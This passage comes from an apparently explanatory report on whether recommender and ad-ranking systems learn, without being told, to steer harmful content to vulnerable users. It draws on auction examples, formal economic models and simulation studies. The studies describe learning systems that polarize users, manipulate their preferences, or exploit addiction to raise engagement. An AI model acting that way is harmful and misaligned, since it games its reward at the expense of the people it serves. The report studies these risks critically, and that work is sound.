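# Do engagement-optimizing recommenders learn to target vulnerable users without being told to?

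## How a ranking system could target a weakness that nobody named

A recommender is a computer system that ranks content or advertisements for each user by predicted response. Recommenders order the posts on X and Instagram, choose the next video on YouTube, and pick the ads that run between posts and videos. Companies train recommenders largely on engagement, a loose term for clicks, viewing time, replies, purchases and other reactions that a platform can record.

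Some people react strongly to material that harms them. Someone with a gambling disorder may deposit money at an online casino more readily than other people, and someone with an eating disorder may watch weight-loss videos for longer. A system that ranks by predicted response could therefore learn to show them this material without any engineer or advertiser asking for it. Whether recommenders now in use do this is an empirical question.

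### How a feed ranks posts

A platform records what each person opens, likes, skips and lingers over, and its ranking models take that history as their main input. Meta (2025) reports that it trains the large model behind its ads on reactions to ordinary posts as well as to ads, using sequences of up to thousands of events per user. Reading posts about debt one evening can therefore, in principle, affect which ads a person gets the next morning.

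The system then compresses the history into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes a person's behaviour. Training pushes people who behave alike towards similar lists. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a design in which one model computes these embeddings in advance, without reference to any particular ad, and stores them. When an ad slot opens, a second, faster model combines the stored embedding with fresh signals from the user and weighs the person's past behaviour against the specific ad. Engineers used to write many of the inputs by hand, such as a count of sports posts clicked that week, but they now do much less of this. In the documentation for its "For You" feed, X (2026) states that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and relies on the model to infer relevance from engagement history. The code may therefore contain no line that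 reads "interested in dieting", so an inspector learns very little from finding no line that reads "eating disorder".

Ranking begins with a shortlist of posts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 code from the finished timeline back to its inputs and found four stages: sourcing gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, ranking scores them, filtering removes old or unsafe ones, and mixing adds the ads. For posts from accounts the user does not follow, X's 2026 version compares the user's embedding with each post's embedding and keeps the closest matches.

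For every candidate the model then estimates the probability of 15 separate actions. They include a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a pause to read ("dwell"), and also a block, a mute and a report. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the probabilities in this formula as a forecast and the weights as a judgment made by the platform. In the code X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0. Under the 2023 weights, a post with predicted rates of 1% for a reply, 2% for a repost and 10% for a like scores 0.205, which beats the 0.177 scored by a post with rates of 0.2%, 5% and 20%. If only the reply weight changes to 5.0, the second post wins,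 0.16 to 0.12. Someone at the company decided what a reply is worth, but nobody had to decide which people should see the second post.

Because the score is a sum, one strong prediction can make up for several weak ones. Li and Gao call this property fungibility in their study of misinformation. If dwell carries enough weight, a post that a person stares at for a long time can rank high for them even if they never like it or reply to it. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, which protects people who are likely to use them, but a person who feels compelled to look may not use them.

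Finally, the platform retrains the model on users' logged reactions. Users could react only to the posts the feed showed them, so the model's earlier choices shape the data that trains the next version. Meta continuously refreshes its main ads models in this way.

Outsiders can check only some of this. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where X's running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company did not release, and the components that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect.

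### Ad targeting, ad delivery and the auction

In advertising, both the advertiser and the platform affect who sees an ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) separates the process into two phases. The advertiser first supplies the ad, sets a budget or bid, and chooses who is eligible to see it. This choice of audience is *ad targeting*. The platform then decides which eligible people actually see the ad, which is *ad delivery*. An advertiser can narrow the audience by age, place, interests or an uploaded customer list, or it can use *default targeting*, leaving the ad open to all adults in a country and letting the platform select among them. In documentation quoted in the paper, Facebook promises to show an ad to the people in the audience "who are likely to get you that optimization event", meaning the click, sale or other result the advertiser chose.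 *Delivery skew* is a difference between the eligible audience and the people the ad reaches. Ali and colleagues measured it by gender and race in ads they had targeted neutrally.

Delivery runs through an auction, held each time a slot opens in front of someone. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the score that Meta uses:

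Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants. The quality score rates the ad's content. Under auto-bidding, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes it, the advertiser names an audience, a budget and a goal, and the platform sets the bids. Imana and colleagues note that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms of the formula, including the bid. Other companies run similar auctions. LinkedIn, the example in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025), multiplies the bid per click by the predicted click rate, and Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists bids, campaign goals and a quality score as the basis for ranking.

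Suppose an online casino will pay $20 for each new deposit. Meta's *Bidding* (2025) describes ads of this kind, for which the advertiser specifies an event and pays per event. The casino uses default targeting. A rival shoe ad is worth $0.05 per showing, and both ads have the same quality score, so the score cancels out.

For a typical user, the model predicts a 0.1% chance of a deposit. The casino's ad is worth $20 × 0.001 = $0.02, so the shoe ad wins. Another user gambles compulsively, and their history resembles those of people who deposited often. The model predicts a 1% chance for this user, which makes the casino's ad worth $20 × 0.01 = $0.20, four times the shoe ad's $0.05, and it wins. The casino's ad wins for anyone whose predicted rate is above 0.25%. To reverse the result for the second user, the quality score would have to favour the shoe ad by more than $0.15, three times that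 ad's total value. No one entered "problem gambler" into the system. The platform showed this user the casino's ad because the casino bid for deposits and the model predicted that this user was more likely than a typical user to make one.

Real auctions are more complicated, because platforms hold back advertisers who have just reached the same user and spread budgets over the day. More importantly, a rich hobbyist who bets for fun and can afford to lose might have the same 1% predicted rate as a compulsive gambler, and the auction would value the two identically. The auction selects for likely response, so it selects for compulsion only to the extent that compulsion raises the response and leaves some trace in the data.

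Retraining can then reinforce the pattern. The platform now shows the casino's ad mostly to people like the second user, so most of the new deposits in the log come from them. People like the first user rarely see the ad, so the platform gathers little evidence that could correct its estimate for them.

The trace in the data is a *proxy*, a recorded signal that stands in for a trait the system was never given. For the casino, it might be betting at four in the morning or payments at shorter and shorter intervals. There is good reason to think that embeddings can carry such proxies. After a legal settlement with the US government over housing ads, Meta built a system that adjusts ad delivery to even out its balance by gender and estimated race. The module that decides each adjustment receives no individual's gender or race, only an embedding of the potential viewer and a running measurement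 of the imbalance. Imana and colleagues tested the system with real ads and found that it reduces the imbalance. An embedding without a demographic label evidently holds enough information to steer an ad towards one group or another. According to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024), Meta's ordinary delivery also relies on learned embeddings of users and not on its estimates of their race. But gender and race are easy cases because they correlate with much of ordinary behaviour. Showing that embeddings hold usable information about illness or addiction would take separate evidence.

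### Vulnerability and emergent targeting

Here, a *vulnerability* is a lasting or temporary condition that makes a person more likely to respond to something that harms them. Laws have usually listed vulnerable groups, such as minors or people with mental disabilities. Zard (2024), in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, argues instead that vulnerability has layers. Everyone has some baseline vulnerability to influence, and personal traits, circumstances, and an unequal relationship with whoever is influencing them can each add a layer.

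The layered view of vulnerability suits recommenders better than a list of protected groups. A ranking model with fresh signals can respond to a condition that lasts two weeks, such as the aftermath of a job loss, which no such list would include. But the layered view also makes vulnerability harder to measure, because researchers can recruit people with a diagnosed eating disorder far more easily than people who are vulnerable for only a couple of weeks.

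*Emergent targeting* occurs when a system learns to steer harmful material to vulnerable people although nobody specified that group. A casino that buys and uploads a list of people who have sought help for gambling has done the targeting itself, and the remedy is to stop the casino. In an older and milder case that Zard recounts, the American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had disclosed a pregnancy, built a "pregnancy prediction" score, and mailed suitable offers to other shoppers whose baskets looked similar. The method relied on proxies, but somebody at Target had named pregnancy as the thing to predict, whereas in the casino auction the system is told to predict deposits.

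Some cases fall in between. Facebook has long let advertisers upload a list of customers and ask for a "lookalike" audience of similar people. A casino that uploads its most frequent depositors has chosen a list that may be full of problem gamblers, even though it never typed "problem gambler". The advertiser and the platform both contribute to the outcome, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

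Emergent targeting also uses the same computation as ordinary personalization. The formula that shows casino ads to a compulsive gambler also shows ads for trail shoes to a runner, and it usually serves people better than random ads would. The score doesn't account for the person's condition or what happens to them afterwards, which are what distinguish the harmful case. This makes the problem hard to see from inside a company, because a rise in the casino's conversion rate looks like success on every dashboard that tracks conversions.

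### Why intent is a poor test

Much of the public argument on this subject uses the word "manipulation". Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed definitions of it from philosophy and computer science and found that they vary along four axes:

- *Incentive*: influencing people in a certain way would raise the reward that the system receives in training.
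- *Intent*: the system can be understood as carrying out "a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects its objective.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: on one account, the person would have been better off overall had the system not acted.

The casino auction fits the criteria of covertness and harm fairly well. A user who sees the casino ad can't know that it appeared because their predicted deposit rate was ten times the usual one, and they may well lose money. The auction fits the incentive criterion less clearly, because Carroll and colleagues mean an incentive to *change* people, and the auction only has to find someone whose deposit rate is already high. They point out that no system can make a person addicted in a single step, but one that optimizes over a longer time horizon might gain by shifting a person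 gradually. They add that repeated retraining and tuning could push even a short-sighted system in that direction. Emergent targeting can arise without any of this, in a system that optimizes one showing at a time and doesn't change anyone.

Intent is the hardest part to settle. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and rated it at least as good as any of them under its own model of the world. By that definition, a platform's auction intends to show every ad that wins, including ads for shoes. A stricter definition, modelled on criminal law, also requires that the system foresee the result. The auction foresees the deposit only in the sense that it estimates its probability. It has no estimate for the unpaid rent, because no term in the score represents rent. Perhaps something inside the model corresponds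 to compulsive gambling, but a researcher would need access to the model's internals and a reliable way of reading them to establish that. Carroll and colleagues find no consensus on how to measure intent in such systems, or on how much of it should count.

Defining manipulation without reference to intent also has a drawback, because the definition could include accidents. Recommenders sometimes show items more or less at random to see how people react, and one of these trials might put a harmful post in front of a fragile person.

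Carroll and colleagues describe a proposed behavioural test that treats a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. This test cannot distinguish casino ads shown to compulsive gamblers from shoe ads shown to runners. The system would pass in both cases, because after some retraining it would move the casino ads elsewhere if the gamblers stopped depositing, and the shoe ads if the runners stopped buying shoes.

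Zard instead considers the conduct of people. His definition of manipulation includes cases in which someone sets out to influence a person and disregards the fact that part of the influence stays hidden. A company that sells deposits by the thousand and never checks whose they are could plausibly meet that definition, whatever happens inside its model. This is a sensible way to think about responsibility, but it does not settle whether vulnerable people are getting more of the harmful material, which has to be known first.

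We can say that a ranking system targets a weakness without showing intent, as long as the pattern is systematic. A gambler may see one casino ad by chance, but if the system reliably tends to show such ads to gamblers across many people, even when the advertiser's choices stay fixed, it has learned that tendency.

Carroll and colleagues see some evidence that real recommenders may have learned manipulative behaviour. They cite the spread of clickbait and angry posts, which platforms have had to demote manually and which would make sense if ranking models had learned to favour sensational language. They grant that other causes, such as what people choose to post and share, probably play a part. Nearly everyone has a weakness for sensational material, so the example is weaker evidence that a system can identify the people whom a given kind of material hurts most.

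### Four claims that need separate evidence

The charge that recommenders "target vulnerable users" bundles together four claims, and each requires a different comparison.

| Claim | What it asserts | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Vulnerable people see more of the harmful material than others do | Vulnerable users against other users |
| Attribution | The system's own choices cause part of that gap, beyond what advertisers and users chose | The same people under a different ranking, or an ad's eligible audience against the people it reached |
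| Discovery | The system singles out vulnerable people by learned signals, beyond repeating what they already engaged with | Vulnerable and other users with the same record of engagement |
| Exploitation | The vulnerability itself raises the measured reward, and the person ends up worse off | Responses with and without the vulnerability, and a measure of how the person fares later |

Suppose a woman in recovery from an eating disorder keeps watching diet videos, and they make up 30 of every 100 videos in her feed, against 5 in 100 for the average user. The exposure claim is true of her. But if she follows two dozen diet accounts, a newest-first list of posts from all the accounts she follows might also have given her 30 in 100. In that case the ranking has not increased her exposure, and the attribution claim fails. The discovery claim fails too, because a healthy person who followed and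 watched the same accounts would get the same feed. The exploitation claim can also fail, if she watches no longer than those viewers and does not relapse.

Small changes to the story would change the conclusion. If the plain list would have contained 15 diet videos and the ranked feed contains 30, the system's choices account for part of the gap. It would be discovery if the feed moved from recipes to extreme fasting before she had watched or searched for anything like it, and did so more for people with her condition than for others with the same history. It would be exploitation if her illness kept her watching and she relapsed.

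Whether a recommender appears to cause harm depends on the alternative it is compared with, and no choice of alternative is neutral. Carroll and colleagues list several candidates: random recommendations, newest posts first, a competitor's system, or no platform at all.

A ranking system can exploit a weakness without discovering it. A rule that repeats whatever a person last watched discovers nothing, but it could still seriously harm someone who cannot stop watching. So showing that a platform never infers anyone's illness would not rule out exploitation. The casino example meets the criteria for exposure, attribution and exploitation if the compulsive user is worse off for the deposits. Whether it also involves discovery depends on how the system arrived at the 1%. The system discovered something new if it based the estimate on sleepless nights and a pattern of small loans, but not if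 it relied on the person's clicks on a dozen earlier casino ads.

Evidence on these questions comes from simulations, ad experiments, test accounts, internal company research and records of what real users saw. Each kind has to be weighed against each of the four claims separately. A log of one person's feed can support the claim about exposure without settling the other three. An ad experiment with fixed targeting can provide evidence about attribution, but it may not show whether the people it reached were vulnerable or were harmed.

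## What economic and formal models predict

Economists and computer scientists have used formal models to work out when a system that maximizes profit or engagement would gain from a user's weakness. They can prove that the incentive exists under stated assumptions, and that harm can follow even if nobody at the company wants it. These proofs do not show how often this happens on real platforms, because that depends on quantities the models take as given, such as how long a bad product keeps looking good to a particular person.

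### A platform that knows which products look better than they are

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, study a platform that sells to someone who learns about products by using them. Some bad products hide their flaws for a while. The paper's examples include mobile games such as Candy Crush, which win players over with polished graphics and early success and then earn money from in-game purchases. Acemoglu and colleagues call this property *glossiness*. Their model uses these quantities:

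- θ is the product's quality, either 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and it never changes.
- α is 1 while a bad product is still glossy and 0 otherwise. A bad product starts out glossy with probability λ, and a good product is never glossy.
- ρ is the rate at which the gloss wears off.
- γ is the rate at which a buyer of a bad product finds out about it once the gloss has gone.
- μ is the user's estimate of the chance that the product is good. It rises as long as no bad news arrives.
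- r is the rate at which both sides discount the future.

Each purchase gives the user θ minus the price. The user accepts any price up to μ, so the platform charges μ. At first, both sides have the same information. The platform offers the product with the highest μ until bad news arrives, then moves to the next one, and the user breaks even on average.

The platform then gains access to data on the purchases, page visits and reviews of people with similar characteristics, and uses it to estimate which products will appeal to this user more than their quality warrants. In the model, the platform learns every product's starting α perfectly. The user does not realize this, so does not treat the platform's offers as clues.

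The platform's profit Π always rises as a result. What happens to the user's benefit U depends on ρ:

If ρ is high enough: U(with data) > U(without data)

If ρ is low enough: U(with data) < U(without data)

The two cut-offs depend on r, γ and λ, and the theorems do not establish what happens between them. In the model, the platform's knowledge helps users when gloss fades quickly and harms them when it lasts.

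Suppose that a user thinks each of two products is equally likely to be good or bad, that λ is one half, and that gloss never wears off. The platform knows that the first product is glossy, and therefore worthless, and that the second is not glossy, so it has a two-thirds chance of being good. Both start at a price of 0.50. If the platform sells the first, no bad news ever comes, and the price climbs towards 0.67. If it sells the second, there is a one-in-three chance that bad news will eventually end the sales. The platform therefore sells the worthless product. If the gloss faded quickly, bad news would soon stop those sales, and the second product would be the better choice for both the platform and the user.

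A larger catalogue makes this worse when gloss lasts and the user has little idea which products are good. In the example, each product has a one-in-four chance of being glossy, so the chance that at least one is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten.

The model has only one kind of user. Acemoglu and colleagues list the effect of users with different levels of sophistication as an open question, and it is the one that matters most for vulnerable people. A summary on the Brookings Institution's website, *A model of behavioral manipulation*, treats short-lived gloss as equivalent to users finding and correcting their mistakes. If ρ depends partly on the user, the same data would help quick learners and hurt slow ones. This is a natural extension of the theorem, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not prove it.

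The result also depends on users being naive. If users drew inferences from what the platform offered, they could treat any departure from the product they rated highest as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could not use its extra knowledge. The model also assumes that the platform already knows which products are glossy for whom, so it is not evidence that a recommender would discover this on its own.

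### Which buyers a persuader would choose

Persuasive ads need not target the most vulnerable people. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) models an advertiser that can raise each person's willingness to pay by a chosen amount, at a cost that grows with the size of the increase. In the paper's example, initial valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a single seller sets one price. Without ads, the seller charges 1/2. If ads must raise everyone's valuation equally, the price rises to 4/7. With precise targeting, it rises to about 0.82, because the seller can choose people who value the product at somewhat less than the price and raise their valuations exactly to it. Those people pay more than they originally thought the product was worth, and everyone who would have bought it anyway pays a higher price.

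The seller in this model spends nothing on its keenest buyers. A compulsive gambler who would deposit money without seeing an ad is one of them, so advertising to him would be a waste. An auction that ranks by predicted deposits would still show him the ad, because the prediction includes deposits he would make without it. The predicted targets therefore depend on whether the system estimates how users will respond or how much the ad changes their response.

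Precise targeting could also help consumers. In the same example, ads chosen to benefit buyers would lower the price to about 0.27. Dai and Koh find that a ban on targeting or a tax on ads might reduce the harm but could not leave consumers better off than with no ads.

### When time spent and welfare diverge

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that has no profit motive. Its only goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

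Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side's preferences count as the user's real ones. The considered side gets value v from each item, gives up W (what the time is worth elsewhere), and stays interested after each item with probability q. Once that interest ends, further items bring no value but still cost W. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive side, in which case the user moves on to the next item without making a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. On average:

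Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers the items that came after.

When v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a user watches five items and gains 5 if moreishness p is zero. At p = 0.8, the session grows to nine items and the gain shrinks to 1. At p = 5/6, it reaches ten items and the gain is zero. Above that, the user's considered side expects a loss, and the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes session length always leaves the user with zero gain.

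The platform cannot detect this from its session data. Content with p = 0 and q = 8/9 also produces sessions of nine items, but the user gains 9 instead of 1.

The paper does not work through a case in which such a system singles out a vulnerable person, but its formulas can be extended to show how this might happen. With v = 2 and W = 1 as before, suppose that recipe videos interest each of two users for five items on average and hook neither. Diet videos interest each user for four items on average, but they also hook one of them, a woman in recovery from an eating disorder, with p = 0.75. Her sessions last seven items with diet videos and five with recipes, while the other user's last four and five. A system that maximizes each person's session length only has to predict how long each will stay. It gives the diet videos to her alone, and her benefit falls from 5 to 1.

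Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximizing the time users spend comes close to maximizing their welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Their model also limits harm because it assumes that users correctly estimate their average benefit and stay away if it is negative. People with an addiction, however, may keep coming back even when they expect to regret it. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness leaves out part of addiction, including how past consumption changes what a person gets from later consumption.

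### Users who try to steer the system

A user who notices the problem might try to retrain the feed by skipping tempting items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead such a user has to look. In the main case there are two kinds of content. Everyone spends longer on kind *a*, but some users get more reward from kind *b*. A user's considered side decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive side decides for how long. Skipping an *a* item gives up its reward now in exchange for more *b* items later. When other users' habits tilt the system strongly towards *a*, skipping is worthwhile only if the user looks further ahead than this number of steps:

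r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards from each kind of item. If *b* is worth 10 and *a* is worth 5, the user must look more than two steps ahead. If *a* is worth 9, the threshold is ten steps. Users with shorter horizons engage fully with *a*, which is what the engagement-maximizing system favours. Steering is easier when users can send a signal that slightly reduces their reward. If *a* items hold people twice as long as *b* items, and an extra click to show disinterest reduces the reward by 0.5, the ten-step threshold falls to six.

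The burden is greatest for people who find it hard to think ahead, who may include people with a compulsion, and for people with rare interests, because the majority sets the system's default. But Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them. If a user knew that *a* had negative value for them, the threshold would drop below one step and even the most short-sighted user would skip it. The result therefore applies to content that a person finds somewhat rewarding, not to content they recognize as harmful and can refuse.

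### Predicting one click or planning many

The casino auction described earlier accounted for only the next showing, so it could target an existing weakness, but making that weakness worse brought it no benefit. A system that plans over many steps can also increase its total reward by creating a weakness, since it can give up some reward now to make a person more responsive later.

In the auction example, a casino ad was worth $0.02 when shown to a typical user and $0.20 when shown to a compulsive gambler, while a shoe ad was worth $0.05 for either. Suppose, for illustration, that ten casino ads would turn a typical user into a compulsive gambler. Showing those ten ads instead of shoe ads would lose $0.30, but each later casino ad would earn $0.15 more than a shoe ad. A system that planned more than twelve showings ahead would therefore earn more by showing the casino ads, while one that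 considered a single showing at a time would always show this user the shoe ad.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simplified setting in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. The paper proves that if the long-run average reward is higher once the person has changed, then every strategy that is optimal over a long enough horizon causes the change.

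Optimizing for engagement over a longer horizon can remove the incentive to show clickbait, which wins the next click but erodes trust. YouTube tested longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender in which a longer horizon removes clickbait but also makes it possible to discover strategies that form addictive habits. They leave open whether real recommenders discover such strategies. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes optimizing for long-term engagement as a growing trend.

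### How retraining and selection lengthen the horizon

Through repeated retraining, a company can end up with a recommender that plans for the long term without setting out to build one. Many recommenders predict a long-term measure for each candidate, such as total viewing time in the session, and show the candidate with the highest prediction. YouTube was doing this in 2016. The first version of such a model learns which videos tend to start long sessions when the old system picks the videos that follow. Once the company deploys the new model, viewers get different follow-up videos, and the new logs record how long sessions last with those videos. The next version learns from the new logs, and the cycle repeats.

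Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that each round works like a step of reinforcement learning, which finds by trial and error the sequences of actions that produce the most reward. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process reaches the strategy a long-term planner would choose. The system then in effect optimizes over the longest period covered by the measure it predicts. They add that accurate long-term predictions are hard to obtain, that users and content keep changing, and that filters and diversity rules may weaken the effect by an unknown amount.

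Selection among models can have a similar result. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, set up a game in which a selfish move adds 0.5 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. They trained learners to maximize only the current round's reward, and these almost always made the selfish move, as intended. Then they trained groups of learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners often avoided the selfish move, which lowered their current reward but raised the next round's, although the reward they were trained on had not changed.

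The same procedure improved a toy news recommender's accuracy faster, but also shifted users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that seeing a topic increased interest in it. The experiment therefore shows that selection can amplify such an effect, but not that the effect exists in real users. A company that runs several ranking models and keeps the one with the best monthly figures selects in a similar way, even if each model predicts only the next click.

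Optimizing for prediction accuracy can harm users. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, point out that a platform can reduce its prediction error either by improving its forecasts or by pushing people towards what it forecast. In their extreme example, the maker of a stress-reduction app buys predictions of mental health risk to help people at high risk, but the platform's predictions look better if those people do become ill. The argument is purely formal, and they offer no new evidence that platforms do this.

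### Forces that could protect vulnerable users

There is a serious case that markets will prevent much of this harm. Personalization often benefits people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalized rankings benefited consumers substantially more than showing everyone the same bestseller ranking, although the gains were uneven. Companies also have reasons to avoid hurting the people they depend on.

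Exploiting users can reduce revenue because harmed users may leave. Someone who has a 1% chance of quitting after each visit makes 100 visits on average. If exploiting a weakness raises revenue per visit by 20% and the chance of quitting to 1.1%, visits fall to about 91 and total revenue grows by 9%. If the chance of quitting rises to 1.3% instead, total revenue falls by 8%. Exploitation reduces total revenue when it raises the chance of quitting by a larger percentage than it raises revenue per visit. The risk of losing revenue this way protects people who can judge their own losses and leave, but it does much less for people who are vulnerable because they cannot stop. It also has no effect on a system that scores only the next click, unless someone at the company notices the departures and changes the system.

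Advertisers may not want vulnerable customers, who can bring refunds, complaints and bad publicity, though fraudulent advertisers have little reputation to lose. In the auction example, the casino bid $20 per deposit and would keep winning the compulsive gambler unless its bid fell below $5. If the casino could identify such customers, it might lower its bid for them or exclude them. Otherwise it would have to lower its bid for everyone, and it would go below $5 only if the average deposit lost more than three quarters of its value.

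Regulators can make targeting unprofitable if the expected penalty, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the extra profit. That chance may be small when nobody instructed the system to target anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limits on data collection, more transparency, and support for rival platforms that can commit to different data practices. In their model, though, withholding the data would also remove the benefit users get when a product's gloss fades quickly.

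The remaining argument is that companies increasingly care about retention, and people stay with services that are good for them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, accepts that higher retention "should reflect greater consumer welfare" but makes no precise claims about welfare, because the mechanisms behind people's choices can have different welfare interpretations. Retention goals discourage clickbait and other tricks that people come to resent. They reverse the prediction for vulnerable users only if the harm makes those users come back less within the period that the company measures.

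## Training experiments with simulated users

The formal models show when a system would gain from influencing people, and training experiments test whether a learning system would discover how to do it. Researchers build simulated users, give the learning system a reward such as clicks or thumbs-up ratings, and watch what it does. The researchers also decide how the simulated users react, so the results are better evidence about learning systems than about people.

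### Recommenders that learn to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, traced the causal links between a recommendation, the user's hidden preferences and later clicks. A recommendation can earn a click on the item itself, which is what designers want. It can also change what the user prefers, and so earn clicks on later items. *User tampering* means using this second route, and the paper defines it in two steps:

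- Tampering is *learnable* if the system's recommendations can change the user's preferences and the change would raise the system's expected reward.
- A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

This definition requires neither intent nor harm. A music service that plays easy jazz so that a listener will enjoy more jazz later would count as tampering.

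In the simulation, the learner made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. A "strong left" user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans added a rule, based on studies of social media, that articles from the opposing side raise users' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75%.

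With left-wing users, the learner showed left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session and recorded the reactions. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which the users now clicked on more often. For the strong left user, showing seven right-wing articles lost about 2.1 expected clicks, but showing fifteen left-wing articles afterward could gain up to 5.25. The learner did the reverse with right-wing users. It used neither pattern with centrists, because changing them would not have gained more clicks than it lost.

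The recommender's only inputs were counts of what it had shown and what the user had clicked on. It learned to identify which users were worth changing from a few of their reactions, and this also worked on users who were not part of its training. The result is relevant to whether recommenders learn to target vulnerable users without being told to, although the trait this one detected was a political leaning, not a vulnerability.

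A much simpler recommender got similar rewards by choosing the first ten articles at random and then repeating the source with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that training kept producing the unsafe strategy even though safer ones got about as much reward. But the simple recommender also polarized its users a little by accident, because about a third of its ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, so the comparison is imperfect.

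*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Sparr (2022), found a milder effect in a different simulation. Its simulated users moved towards content close to their own views and away from content far from them, and they could leave the platform. A recommender that received a point per click, and lost one if the user left, shifted opinions only slightly. It gathered users around two moderate positions and showed almost no extreme content. Strong polarization appeared only when Sparr rewarded the system solely for clicks on far-left and far-right content. That system got clicks on 59% of its recommendations, compared with 60% for the ordinary one, so polarizing users would not have increased the ordinary system's reward.

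The two studies used different algorithms. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a simple one that provably converges on the best strategy, whereas Sparr's more realistic one may have missed a manipulation that would have increased engagement. The studies also made different assumptions about how users change their minds and whether they leave the platform. Whether tampering increases engagement depends on those assumptions, and neither study tested them on real users.

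### Penalizing shifts in preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes a way for a company to predict such effects before it launches a new recommender. A neural network uses the items that past users saw and the ones they chose to estimate how their preferences develop. It can then simulate a user under the new recommender by predicting the next choice, adding it to the user's history, and repeating. The method has to assume how preferences lead to choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

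Designers then name some "safe shifts", which are changes in preferences that they are willing to trust. The paper uses two reference points: the user's starting preferences, and the preferences the user would develop if the recommender picked items at random. The second is a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. The training reward becomes:

Reward = engagement under current preferences + engagement under starting preferences + engagement under random-feed preferences

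Suppose a user's interest in extreme diet videos starts at 0.1 but would rise to 0.9 after a month of watching them, while their interest in recipes stays at 0.6. A system that counts only current engagement would end up ranking the diet videos above the recipes, 0.9 to 0.6. The new reward adds together a video's value under the user's initial interests, their current interests and the interests they would have had after a random feed. If a random feed would have left their interest in diet videos at 0.1, the recipes score higher, 1.8 to 1.1.

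In the paper's simulation, the penalty had a large effect on recommenders that plan ahead:

| Recommender | Engagement | Engagement under starting preferences | Engagement under random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One choice at a time, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

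Without the penalty, the planning system got the most engagement by shifting users toward preferences that made their behavior more predictable. The items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30%. The paper calls the loss slight, and it is only 8% when compared with the unpenalized system that considers one choice at a time. A company that already had the planning system would probably judge the loss by the 30% figure.

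These figures come from training with direct access to the simulated users. When the researchers trained on the learned user model instead, the penalized system did almost as well. The learned model underestimated how far the unpenalized system departed from the safe shifts, but it still ranked the two systems correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded.

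The penalty has a more basic limit for vulnerable users, because it discourages the recommender from changing them but not from exploiting them as they are. If a compulsive gambler already values casino content at 0.9 and would still do so after a random feed, that content scores 2.7, well above the recipes.

### A chatbot that learned whom to encourage

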